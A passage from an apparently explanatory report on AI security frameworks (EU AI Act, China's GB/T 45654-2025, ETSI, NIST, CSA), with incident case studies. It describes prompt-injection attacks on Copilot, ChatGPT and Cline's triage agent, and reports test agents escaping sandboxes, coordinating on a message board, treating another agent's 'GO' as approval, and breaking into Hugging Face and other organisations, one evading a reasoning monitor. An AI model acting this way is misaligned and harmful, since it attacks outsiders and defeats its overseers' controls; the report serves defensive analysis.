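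One set of requests, on safety and security, covered how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, use outside experts to test them, and monitor them after release. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

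The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. For some AI systems the AI Office supervises, a company may ignore a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it sends a false or misleading answer. For general-purpose models, Mondaq describes a power to require documents and information. Each request must set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

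By November all the companies had replied, and the AI Office was analysing the answers. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were involved, and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

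Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Developers can report only the incidents they notice, so the reporting duty depends on their logs and monitoring.

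It isn't clear whether the Act covers these incidents, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about its reach. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and a developer could argue that this exemption includes internal security tests. A counterargument is that signatories have agreed to follow the *Safety and Security Chapter*, which treats evaluation as part of a model's whole life. But the Code is a way of complying with the Act, so it probably can't extend the Act to activities the Act exempts.

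Constantin also said the AI Office was already investigating the two companies. But in November, Virkkunen still described an investigation as a possible next step, so "asking questions" seems more accurate.

### China's requirements for generative AI

China published its first detailed requirements in February 2024 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from SAC/TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. A national standard with almost the same full title, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025).

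The standard applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public, whether they developed the model or only run it. It would cover the support assistant once the company opened it to customers in China, but not while only employees used it.

Both documents have a broad idea of security. The Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security", and the standard lists 31 risks that are nearly all about content:

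| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate medical information |

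A few of the 31 risks can result from an attack. For example, someone might get a chatbot to reveal trade secrets or personal details from its training data. But the list doesn't include theft of the weights or prompt injection. Separate clauses cover protection against attacks, and they have no numerical thresholds.

### Rules on training data

Before collecting data from a source, such as a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset, the provider has to check a random sample. It may not collect from the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means that it contains one of the first 29 risks. The provider has to check again after collection and may not train on data from a source that fails. Before training, it also has to filter all data from the sources that passed.

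The standard also requires providers to use more than one data source for each language and each type of data, such as text or images. They must combine any foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio. They need a contract for commercial data, consent for personal data, and collection records for data they gather themselves. They must also follow a website's instructions not to collect its pages.

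The rule on collection records helps against the domain-buying attack on datasets that are only lists of web addresses. Under the Chinese standard, data behind such links counts as collected by the provider, so the provider must have records for it. The suggested assessment includes checking at least 1,000 items for details such as the source and time of collection. The ETSI standard only recommends recording these details.

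The 5% rule gives almost no protection against poisoning. Suppose an attacker has planted one page in every 10,000. The chance that a random sample of 4,000 pages contains at least one of them is:

1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

Even if a reviewer sees a planted page, the page may contain nothing illegal, and one bad page would make up far less than 5% of the sample.

### Keywords, test questions and refusals

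The standard's assessment methods describe a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which the provider updates at least once a week. It should contain at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, so the provider has considerable freedom in choosing the rest.

To test what the model generates, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it at least monthly. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and the provider also uses keywords or classification models to check answers to at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

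The test uses the model's raw output, before any filter, so users may see fewer unacceptable answers than the test allows. If a filter in the live service stopped 90% of the unacceptable answers, ten of the 100 would reach the user. The result also depends on the questions, which the provider writes. A provider that wrote easy questions, or trained the model on very similar ones, could pass without having a safer model.

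To test refusals, the provider writes at least 500 questions the model should refuse and at least 500 it should answer, then samples at least 300 from each set. The model should refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions from the first set and at most 5% of those from the second.

The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender and health, so a provider can't pass by blocking every question about politics. This is a better test than many Western filters undergo, because it measures both the bad requests a filter stops and the harm it does to legitimate users.

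The two documents contain nearly the same numbers, but not with the same force:

| Check | Threshold | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal and unhealthy content in a data source | At most 5% | Required | Required |
| Acceptable training data, manual check of at least 4,000 items | At least 96% | Required | For reference |
| Acceptable training data, automated check of at least 10% | At least 98% | Required | For reference |
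| Keywords | At least 10,000 | Recommended | For reference |
| Questions for testing generated content | At least 2,000 | Recommended | For reference |
| Acceptable answers | At least 90% | Required | Required |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | At least 95% | Required | For reference |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | At most 5% | Required | For reference |

"For reference" means the number is in an appendix of suggested assessment methods. The main text of the 2025 standard still requires the model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, but doesn't set an allowed error rate. Assessors will probably use the appendix's methods anyway, because they are ready-made.

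The rule on suspending users also became looser. In 2024, providers had to act after three prohibited inputs in a row or five in a day. They now set their own limits and announce them to users.

### Conventional controls in the Chinese standard

The standard also requires several controls that would be familiar to a Western security team. Providers have to:

- separate the training environment from the one that runs the live model, either physically or through measures such as separate virtual networks;
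- regularly audit their code and development frameworks for vulnerabilities, and fix them;
- monitor inputs for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks;
- keep backups of data, models and tools, with a plan for recovery;
- regularly inspect the model for backdoors and deal with any they find.

The 2025 standard adds the backdoor inspection, which is the most ambitious of these requirements given the limits of current detection methods. The standard suggests fine-tuning as one way to remove backdoors, although some survive it. An assessor would look for a detection method and records of its use. This evidence would show that the provider searched for backdoors, but the model could still contain one.

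The 2025 standard also drops some controls from the 2024 document, including a requirement that providers assess the supply chain for chips, software and computing power, mainly to make sure supplies would continue. It also drops a recommendation to use chips that check their software at startup, and a requirement that providers building on somebody else's model use one already filed with the authorities.

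Both documents contain very little on access control and nothing on encrypting model weights or requiring multifactor authentication. SAC/TC260 says that providers must also follow China's other laws and national standards on cyber security and data protection, so the omission doesn't mean Chinese companies can ignore these measures. But a company that used GB/T 45654-2025 as its only security baseline could leave its model weights open to copying by any employee, even if its chatbot refused every prohibited question.

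### How each regime checks compliance

| | Article 15 | Article 55 | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks first | Usually the developer | The developer | The provider or an outside assessor |
| When | Before the system goes on the market | Throughout the model's life | Before filing, and after important updates |
| Who enforces | Mostly national authorities | The Commission's AI Office | Chinese regulators, through the filing rules and other laws |
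| What can follow a failure | Correction, withdrawal, fines | Evaluation, restricted access, fines | Problems with filing, correction, suspension of the service |

For most high-risk systems on the EU's list of uses, developers will assess their own compliance, but some biometric systems will need an outside assessor. National authorities can then inspect a system, order changes or take it off the market. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of turnover, the same as for general-purpose models. Nobody yet knows how strictly the authorities will enforce Article 15, because it won't apply for at least another year.

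China's procedure is more detailed. Under the 2024 document, a provider must mark every provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", give evidence or reasons, and include the results in a report for its filing. If the provider assesses itself, at least three responsible people must sign the report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment, and the person in charge of its legal part. One person may fill two of these roles. The signatures make it harder for managers to blame a junior engineer for a false report.

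*GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) is listed in the catalogue as a recommended standard, as the "T" in GB/T indicates, so missing a threshold is not automatically an offence. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services are legally binding and require security assessments and filing for services that could influence public opinion. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend a service. Other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, have their own penalties.

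The numerical tests make a Chinese assessment easier to repeat than an EU one. Two assessors using the same questions should get similar results, whereas they could easily disagree about whether a developer's security is "adequate". But the tests measure content, and assessors must still use their own judgement to evaluate a provider's resistance to attack. The Chinese standard's translators also question how enforceable its stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete and release new models so quickly.

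The EU has stronger formal powers over frontier developers, but it also relies on what they say about themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, several AI policy groups, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others object that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They want the Commission to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results, and to follow up the information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary.

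## What incidents in 2025 and 2026 show about the controls

The incidents the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about are unusually well documented because both companies published long reports on them. Two other kinds of incident also tested the controls in these frameworks: attacks through the text a model reads, and thefts of the credentials developers use to publish software.

### Instructions hidden in emails and bug reports

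EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses a company's emails and documents to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When Copilot retrieved the email, it could follow the instructions, look up other company data and send it out in a web request that the attacker could observe. The employee didn't have to click on anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

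The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls this the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, where "real-world" refers to a product in live use. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and knew of no attack on a customer.

Any checks Copilot made on the email didn't stop the instructions. Checking document permissions at retrieval wouldn't have helped either, if the employee was allowed to read the data. The missing control was a limit on what Copilot could do after reading an outsider's email. It had untrusted input, access to private data and a way to send data out, a combination the Agentic Rule of Two forbids without human supervision.

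A similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The data went out from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's own outbound filter and logs might not have detected it. A company that uses a hosted assistant therefore depends on the provider to filter outbound traffic.

In February 2026, an attack of this type seems to have reached real users through the AI coding assistant Cline. According to the company's own report, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline had an AI agent sort the bug reports that anyone could submit on GitHub. The agent could run commands on the machine it worked on, so a stranger could get it to run code by putting instructions in a bug report's title. The agent couldn't change Cline's source code, but it shared temporary storage with the program that published new releases, and an attacker could use this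 to reach the publishing keys.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, but Cline didn't act until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong key for npm, a public registry of software packages. The registry's management page showed no active keys, so nobody noticed the mistake. Eight days later, someone used the remaining key to publish an altered version of Cline that installed another program, OpenClaw, on users' computers. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later.

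The Hacker News (2026) reported that nobody knew who the attacker was or what they wanted. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an outside investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test of the flaw before he announced it and used the same prompt injection to steal the keys.

Cline was missing two controls, least privilege and isolation. Its agent could run commands, which it didn't need to do to sort bug reports, and the agent wasn't isolated from the publishing process. Cline then failed to act on Khan's report, and when it did respond, it deleted the wrong key. The ETSI standard requires a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities, but such a policy does little unless someone acts on the reports.

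The agent's read-only access to the source code and the separate publishing keys for another version of the product limited the damage. Beyond those controls, only luck kept the attack from being worse, because the attacker installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program, but could have installed a password stealer just as easily.

The altered release also shows why a developer should hash every file. The attacker had changed only a settings file, so the main program had the same SHA-256 hash as in the previous release.

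Cline no longer keeps long-lived npm keys, and each release now comes with a signed record linking it to its source code. When staff replace a key, they now have to test that the old one no longer works, rather than trust the management page.

### Stolen publishing credentials

LiteLLM is software that lets an application use models from many providers through one interface. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The malicious code searched a user's machine for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, and sent them to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's own. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes.

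According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the developers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they ran when building new releases. Attackers had compromised the scanner and apparently used it to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials. They then uploaded the malicious versions to PyPI without going through LiteLLM's release process.

If this account is right, the access controls around publishing failed, and attackers got in through a security tool. A scanner doesn't need publishing keys to read code, so developers should apply least privilege to security tools as strictly as to everything else.

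Comparing a download with the hash on PyPI wouldn't have revealed the attack, because the attacker's file was the one that PyPI listed. Users were safe if they had pinned their dependencies to exact earlier versions instead of accepting the latest. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run package pinned its dependencies, so its users were unaffected. Pinning also delays security fixes, so a company that does it needs somebody to review updates.

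Some people installed a malicious version without knowing that they used LiteLLM, because another program they installed depended on it. With an inventory of assets and their dependencies, which the ETSI standard requires, they would have known to check. An outbound allowlist that compares exact addresses would also have blocked the attacker's domain, even though a person could easily mistake it for LiteLLM's.

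LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate, and paused new releases until it had built a release process with isolated environments. It compared earlier releases with the source code and found no other altered versions. It now signs its ready-to-run packages. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), PyPI had deleted both malicious versions by the afternoon.

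Every control that mattered in this incident would apply equally to non-AI software. This somewhat supports RAND's decision to fill most of its baseline with ordinary IT security.

### Agents that attacked outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The tests ran in sandboxes meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, isolated from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents got around both restrictions and exchanged messages on an improvised message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, mainly to find help with their tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200.

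OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service, and security staff open an incident |
| 8 July | Staff have rebuilt the service, but agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
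| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the intrusion |

Isolation failed because the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws. Patching software quickly can't prevent such attacks, but additional barriers can limit their consequences.

OpenAI did not monitor these tests, although it already had software that read its models' written reasoning during many training runs. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

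The handling of the late May sighting was a governance failure. The people who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, so they repaired the service and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on.

Other people's access controls also failed. The agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, all with write access. Hugging Face's own response limited the damage. It had already revoked credentials before OpenAI asked, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

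OpenAI is building stronger sandboxes and adding network controls so that compromising one service isn't enough to reach the internet. It now requires monitoring of all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Hundreds of agents working at once can do a lot in that time, and OpenAI eventually wants software to stop them automatically. It has also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

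OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a test environment run by a partner company had been left connected by mistake, so they didn't have to defeat any isolation.

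Claude got into the organisations' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so ordinary access controls there might have stopped some of the attacks. In one incident, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 systems ran it. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July hadn't noticed anything.

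Anthropic hadn't noticed the incidents either. In August it found a fourth, which had gone undetected since January. US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic had the records all along but had usually reviewed only a sample of them. The ETSI standard allows the same failure because it recommends analysing logs but doesn't require it.

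Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a monitor that can block an agent's attempt to escape before the action runs. Partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards must now check before each test that the environment is sealed. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that may be false.

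In September, Anthropic published a test of whether various controls would have caught the three incidents it had first reported:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitor that blocks actions as they happen | Reliably catches this kind of behaviour |
| Filters against cyberattacks on the released model Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Filter on autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
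| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have caught two and missed Mythos 5 |

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. A firewall that blocks the connection does so regardless of the model's reasoning.

The September assessment also weakens the case for relying on better prompts in place of a closed network, though clear instructions are still worth having. In July, Anthropic thought Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic then replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

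### The model as an actor inside the boundary

In the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, no outsider stole a model or planted text for it to read. The model itself was the attacker, and it started inside the developer's security boundary. A developer therefore has to protect the model from outsiders and also protect outsiders from the model. Three familiar controls get a second purpose:

| Control | Usual purpose | Second purpose |
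|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Keep intruders away from the model | Keep the model away from other systems |
| Outbound filtering | Stop intruders from sending out weights or data | Stop the model from attacking other organisations |
| Agent permissions | Limit what an attacker can do by deceiving the agent | Limit what the agent can do when it exceeds its task unprompted |

The second purpose can require different settings. A limit of one gigabyte a day makes stealing a large model very slow. But if an agent tries to guess passwords on another company's website, and each attempt uses two kilobytes, the same limit allows 500,000 attempts a day. To prevent this attack, the developer also has to restrict where the agent can connect.

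Agents also have to be isolated from one another. A single agent might have given up on a hard test, but agents on the message board could share discoveries and continue one another's work.

During the Hugging Face incident, one agent hesitated because it thought the next step was unauthorised, but it took a "GO" posted on the message board by another agent as permission. An approval rule is useful only if the agents can't imitate the person or program that gives approval, and if something outside the agents checks the approval.

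Some agents need outside access to do their work. The support assistant, for example, has to reach the ticket system. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. When an agent has outside access, the operator has to depend more on narrow permissions and live monitoring.

The models in these tests had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards of released products, so the results don't show that an ordinary office assistant is likely to start breaking into other companies. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

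But whoever runs the model can leave out the safeguards these results depend on. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. A company that downloads such a model will have to supply its own safeguards.

### What incident reports leave out

Companies rarely publish reports about attacks that their controls stopped, and often they don't know that those attacks took place. Because published incidents are mostly failures, they can show that a control is able to fail, but not how often it does. For example, if ten companies report that an attacker got past their input filters, those filters might have stopped half of all attempts or 99.9% of them, and the reports would look much the same.

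Incidents that nobody noticed are also missing. The organisations that Claude broke into couldn't have reported the intrusions, because they didn't know about them until Anthropic got in touch. Companies with good monitoring may even appear less secure than others because they discover more of their own incidents.

The company at fault also usually writes the main account of an incident. OpenAI let outsiders investigate but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Readers therefore depend on OpenAI for information about the warning signs in May and June. The investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except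 where they noted otherwise.

### Surveys of breached companies

Surveys cover far more companies than incident reports do. The most widely quoted figure on AI controls comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*, which is based on research by the Ponemon Institute. It found that 92% of the companies with an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls for their AI systems (Joos, 2026, *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*). In about one in five affected companies, the attacker got in through a compromised API, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service. Of all the breached organisations, 68% lacked policies to oversee AI use, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

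The 92% figure doesn't show that poor access controls caused the incidents. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), all 602 organisations surveyed had suffered a data breach, so there is no comparison group of companies without one. If 92% of all companies lacked adequate AI access controls and the controls made no difference, the figure among victims would also be 92%.

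A comparison within the sample is more suggestive. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* reports that 40% of all the breached organisations applied access controls to AI models and data, so about 60% did not, which is well below 92%. But the two figures may measure different things, since a company can have access controls and still call them inadequate, especially just after an incident.

IBM also sells security products and services, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. That is a reason to examine the survey's methods, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

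In the previous year's survey, 13% of organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls (IBM, 2025). The fall from 97% to 92% isn't good evidence of improvement, because the 97% covers only a small part of that year's sample and the two surveys may have counted different kinds of incident.

The 2026 report also links identity and access management to breaches that cost about $226,000 less than average. Emerging Europe points out that the report's analysis covers each factor in isolation and doesn't establish causation. A company that manages access well probably has other good practices, such as keeping backups and rehearsing its incident response, that could account for much of the saving.

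## Where the frameworks overlap

Incident reports and surveys cannot measure how well a control works. An organisation might therefore choose its controls by counting how many frameworks include each one, on the assumption that a control in all of them must be worth having. The table can be used to make that count for the five kinds of control.

"Required" means anyone who follows the framework has to apply the control, even if following the framework is voluntary. The brackets show where the control appears. "Assumed" means NIST expects the organisation to have the control already, as part of the moderate baseline. NIST (2026) published its outline as a discussion draft, so that column may change. Article 15 of the AI Act won't bind anyone until December 2027.

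| Kind of control | EN 304 223 | NIST outline | CSA matrix | RAND guide | SANS 1.3 | SL5 standard | EU rules | Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Required (5.1.2-6, 5.2.2-1) | Recommended (AC-06) | Required (IAM domain) | Required (CC.ACA-2) | Recommended (limit model behaviour) | Required (two-person rule) | Required in general terms (Article 55) | Almost absent |
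| Infrastructure hardening | Required (5.2.2-2, 5.2.2-3) | Recommended (CM-02, RA-05) | Required (I&S domain) | Required (A.NSI-1, CC.TES-1) | Recommended (conventional controls) | Required (weight enclaves) | Required in general terms (Article 55) | Required (separate training environment) |
| Model integrity | Required (5.2.4-1.2) | Assumed (SI-07) | Required (MDS-08, MDS-09) | Partly required (COP.DIBS-1) | Recommended (AI supply chain) | Required for code (signing) | Required where appropriate (Article 15) | Required (backdoor inspection) |
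| Input and output controls | Inputs required (5.2.1-4.1), output tests recommended (5.2.5-4) | Listed without text (SI-10, SI-15) | Required (AIS-09, AIS-10) | Partly required (II.NSS-2) | Recommended (input and output handling) | Partly required (outbound cap) | Inputs required where appropriate (Article 15) | Required (input monitoring, answer tests) |
| Governance | Required (5.1.2-1, 5.2.1-1) | Assumed (moderate baseline) | Required (GRC domain) | Partly required (HT.STAP-2) | Recommended (governance) | Required (accreditation of secure areas) | Required (Article 55) | Partly required (data-source records) |

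Only one cell is close to empty, mostly because the five kinds are so broad. Almost any AI security framework would cover governance, for example. Specific measures are a better test of agreement.

### The shared core

Eight measures look common enough to form a shared core: least privilege, an asset inventory, separated environments, supply-chain checks, logging, testing before release, incident plans and assigned responsibility. The case for including some of them is stronger than for others.

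Separating environments is the most widely shared control. ETSI and the Chinese standard both require developers to keep training apart from the live system. The CSA matrix has a control on separating production and non-production environments (I&S-05), RAND calls for dividing the network into segments, and the SL5 standard calls for keeping model weights in enclaves. The EU's Code of Practice recommends sandboxes. NIST's outline is weaker on this point and mainly suggests separate accounts for training and running a model.

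Supply-chain checks are nearly as common. Every ETSI provision on the subject contains a "shall", SANS devotes a category to them, and RAND includes them in every phase. Article 15 covers them indirectly, through the duty to deal with poisoned pre-trained components. The Chinese standard covers the sources of training data but no longer covers chip or software suppliers.

Most of the frameworks also call for logging, but they differ on what to log. ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions, while the CSA matrix covers the content of every input and output. The EU AI Act's logging rule is in Article 12, not Article 15 or 55, and requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically.

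Most of the frameworks include some form of testing before release, but the tests have little in common, and a model could pass one and fail another. Chinese providers test whether a model's answers contain prohibited content. Developers following the SL5 standard test code before it runs in an enclave, and developers subject to Article 55 evaluate their models for systemic risks.

The ETSI standard, NIST's outline and the CSA matrix explicitly include least privilege. SANS and RAND apply the same principle to what a model or agent can access. The Chinese standard is the main exception, but China's other cyber security rules apply alongside it.

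The frameworks overlap less clearly on asset inventories. ETSI requires an inventory of all of a system's assets, whereas the EU's Code calls only for a register of where a developer stores unreleased weights, and the Chinese standard calls for records of training data. The overlap on incident plans is also less clear. ETSI requires organisations to write and test them, while Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents, which they could do without a plan.

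Most of the frameworks assign responsibilities to particular types of organisation, but they don't always assign the same responsibility to the same type.

On a strict reading, the frameworks share a fairly small set of controls: separated environments, supply-chain checks, logging, some kind of testing, and someone responsible for each of these. Least privilege would also count if the Chinese standard were read together with related laws.

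### Why the core is so similar

All eight measures are older than modern AI security, and in most of the frameworks they come from earlier security work. NIST's overlays and the SL5 standard start from SP 800-53, which is also one of RAND's sources. Of the CSA matrix's 18 domains, 17 come from cloud security. In a presentation of ETSI's work, Cadzow (2025) lists a report that applies the general Critical Security Controls to AI. CIS, which publishes those controls, does much the same in its companion guides.

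Even the Chinese standard isn't a fully independent check, because China has adopted ISO/IEC 27001 as a national standard.

Some frameworks also share authors. The ETSI standard builds on guidelines that techUK attributes to Britain's NCSC and America's CISA. Both agencies also helped write *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. Apostol Vassilev co-wrote NIST's attack taxonomy and presented NIST's overlay project, which uses that taxonomy. SANS and the OWASP AI Exchange planned a joint set of controls and now use matching categories.

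The frameworks also cite one another. In its guidance on audit policies, the Cloud Security Alliance tells model providers to draw on ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and OWASP's top ten risks for language models. RAND takes many of its threats from OWASP. NIST plans for the overlays to use its guidance on secure software development for generative AI.

This history makes agreement between the frameworks much less informative. Suppose a framework's authors include a useful control with a probability of 90% and a useless one with a probability of 30%. If eight groups decide independently, the chance that all of them include a useful control is higher than the chance that all of them include a useless one by a factor of:

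(0.9 / 0.3)⁸ = 6,561

If one group decides and the other seven copy it, the factor is only:

0.9 / 0.3 = 3

The real frameworks fall between pure copies and independent judgements, because the copying involved some thought and sometimes left things out. But even two fully independent judgements would give a factor of only 9, so agreement among eight frameworks on logging is weak evidence that logging works.

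Some evidence for the core controls is stronger than the frameworks' agreement on them. For example, the attack through Cline's over-privileged agent supports least privilege more strongly than another framework's recommendation would.

### How a crosswalk is made

A crosswalk lets an organisation reuse evidence. If it has already shown an auditor that it meets one framework, the table tells it which parts of another it has probably covered. Making one usually involves five steps:

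1. Choose a source framework and a target framework, and note the edition of each.
2. Split both into single requirements.
3. For each requirement in the source, find the provisions in the target that serve the same purpose.
4. Compare the details, such as who has to act, on which systems and how often.
5. Rate the match as full, partial or absent, and write down what is missing.

The CSA matrix's control on input monitoring maps only partially to ETSI's logging provision (5.4.2-1). The CSA control calls for logging the content of every input. ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions, so a company that recorded only that an employee asked a question at 10:14 could arguably comply. The difference is important because an investigator may need the exact text of a prompt to understand an attack.

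A match can also be full in one direction and partial in the other. NIST's AC-06 applies least privilege to users and to the processes that act for them, while ETSI's provision 5.1.2-6 applies it only to an AI system's permissions on other systems. A company that fully implements AC-06 should therefore also meet the ETSI provision, but one that meets only the ETSI provision may still have employees with far too much access.

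Joining two crosswalks compounds their errors. ETSI's rule on publishing hashes partly matches the matrix's control on signing models (MDS-09), since both help a recipient check a file. MDS-09 partly matches CM-14 in SP 800-53, which requires an organisation to verify a digital signature before installing software it has specified. If both partial matches count as full, a developer that publishes hashes appears to satisfy a control on signatures even if it has signed nothing.

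Crosswalks also go out of date. Input validation was AIS-08 in version 1.0.3 of the CSA matrix but is AIS-09 in version 1.1, where AIS-08 is now API security. A company that used an old crosswalk with the new matrix would file its input validation evidence under API security.

### CSA's official mappings

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) has published mappings from its AI Controls Matrix (AICM) to several frameworks. Reavis (2025) presented the ISO/IEC 42001 mapping as a way to speed up gap analysis in *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping*. CSA's *AICM to EU AI Act Mapping* (2025) compares each control with the Act's articles, recitals and annexes. Recitals explain a law's purpose but don't create duties themselves, so a match with a recital doesn't show that the law requires the control.

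For version 1.1, Bregkou gives results for five targets. "No gap" means the target fully covers a control in the matrix. The last column counts partial matches as full and is not CSA's.

| Target | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | CSA's rating | Partial counted as full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, Germany's criteria for AI cloud services | 85% | 14% | 1% | Highest | 99% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 59% | 39% | 2% | High | 98% |
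| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 28% | 30% | 42% | High | 58% |
| EU AI Act | 20% | 45% | 34% | Moderate | 66% |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile | 7% | 48% | 45% | Lower | 55% |

The results depend heavily on whether partial matches count. Counting them raises NIST's framework from 7% to 55% and moves the AI Act ahead of AIUC-1. One supplier could advertise "66% alignment with the EU AI Act" and another could report 20% using the same data.

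Both figures measure how much of the matrix the Act covers, not how much of the Act a company would satisfy by following the matrix. The two can differ widely. For example, if all ten controls in one framework also appear in a framework with 100, the smaller framework covers only 10% of the larger one, even though the larger one covers all of the smaller.

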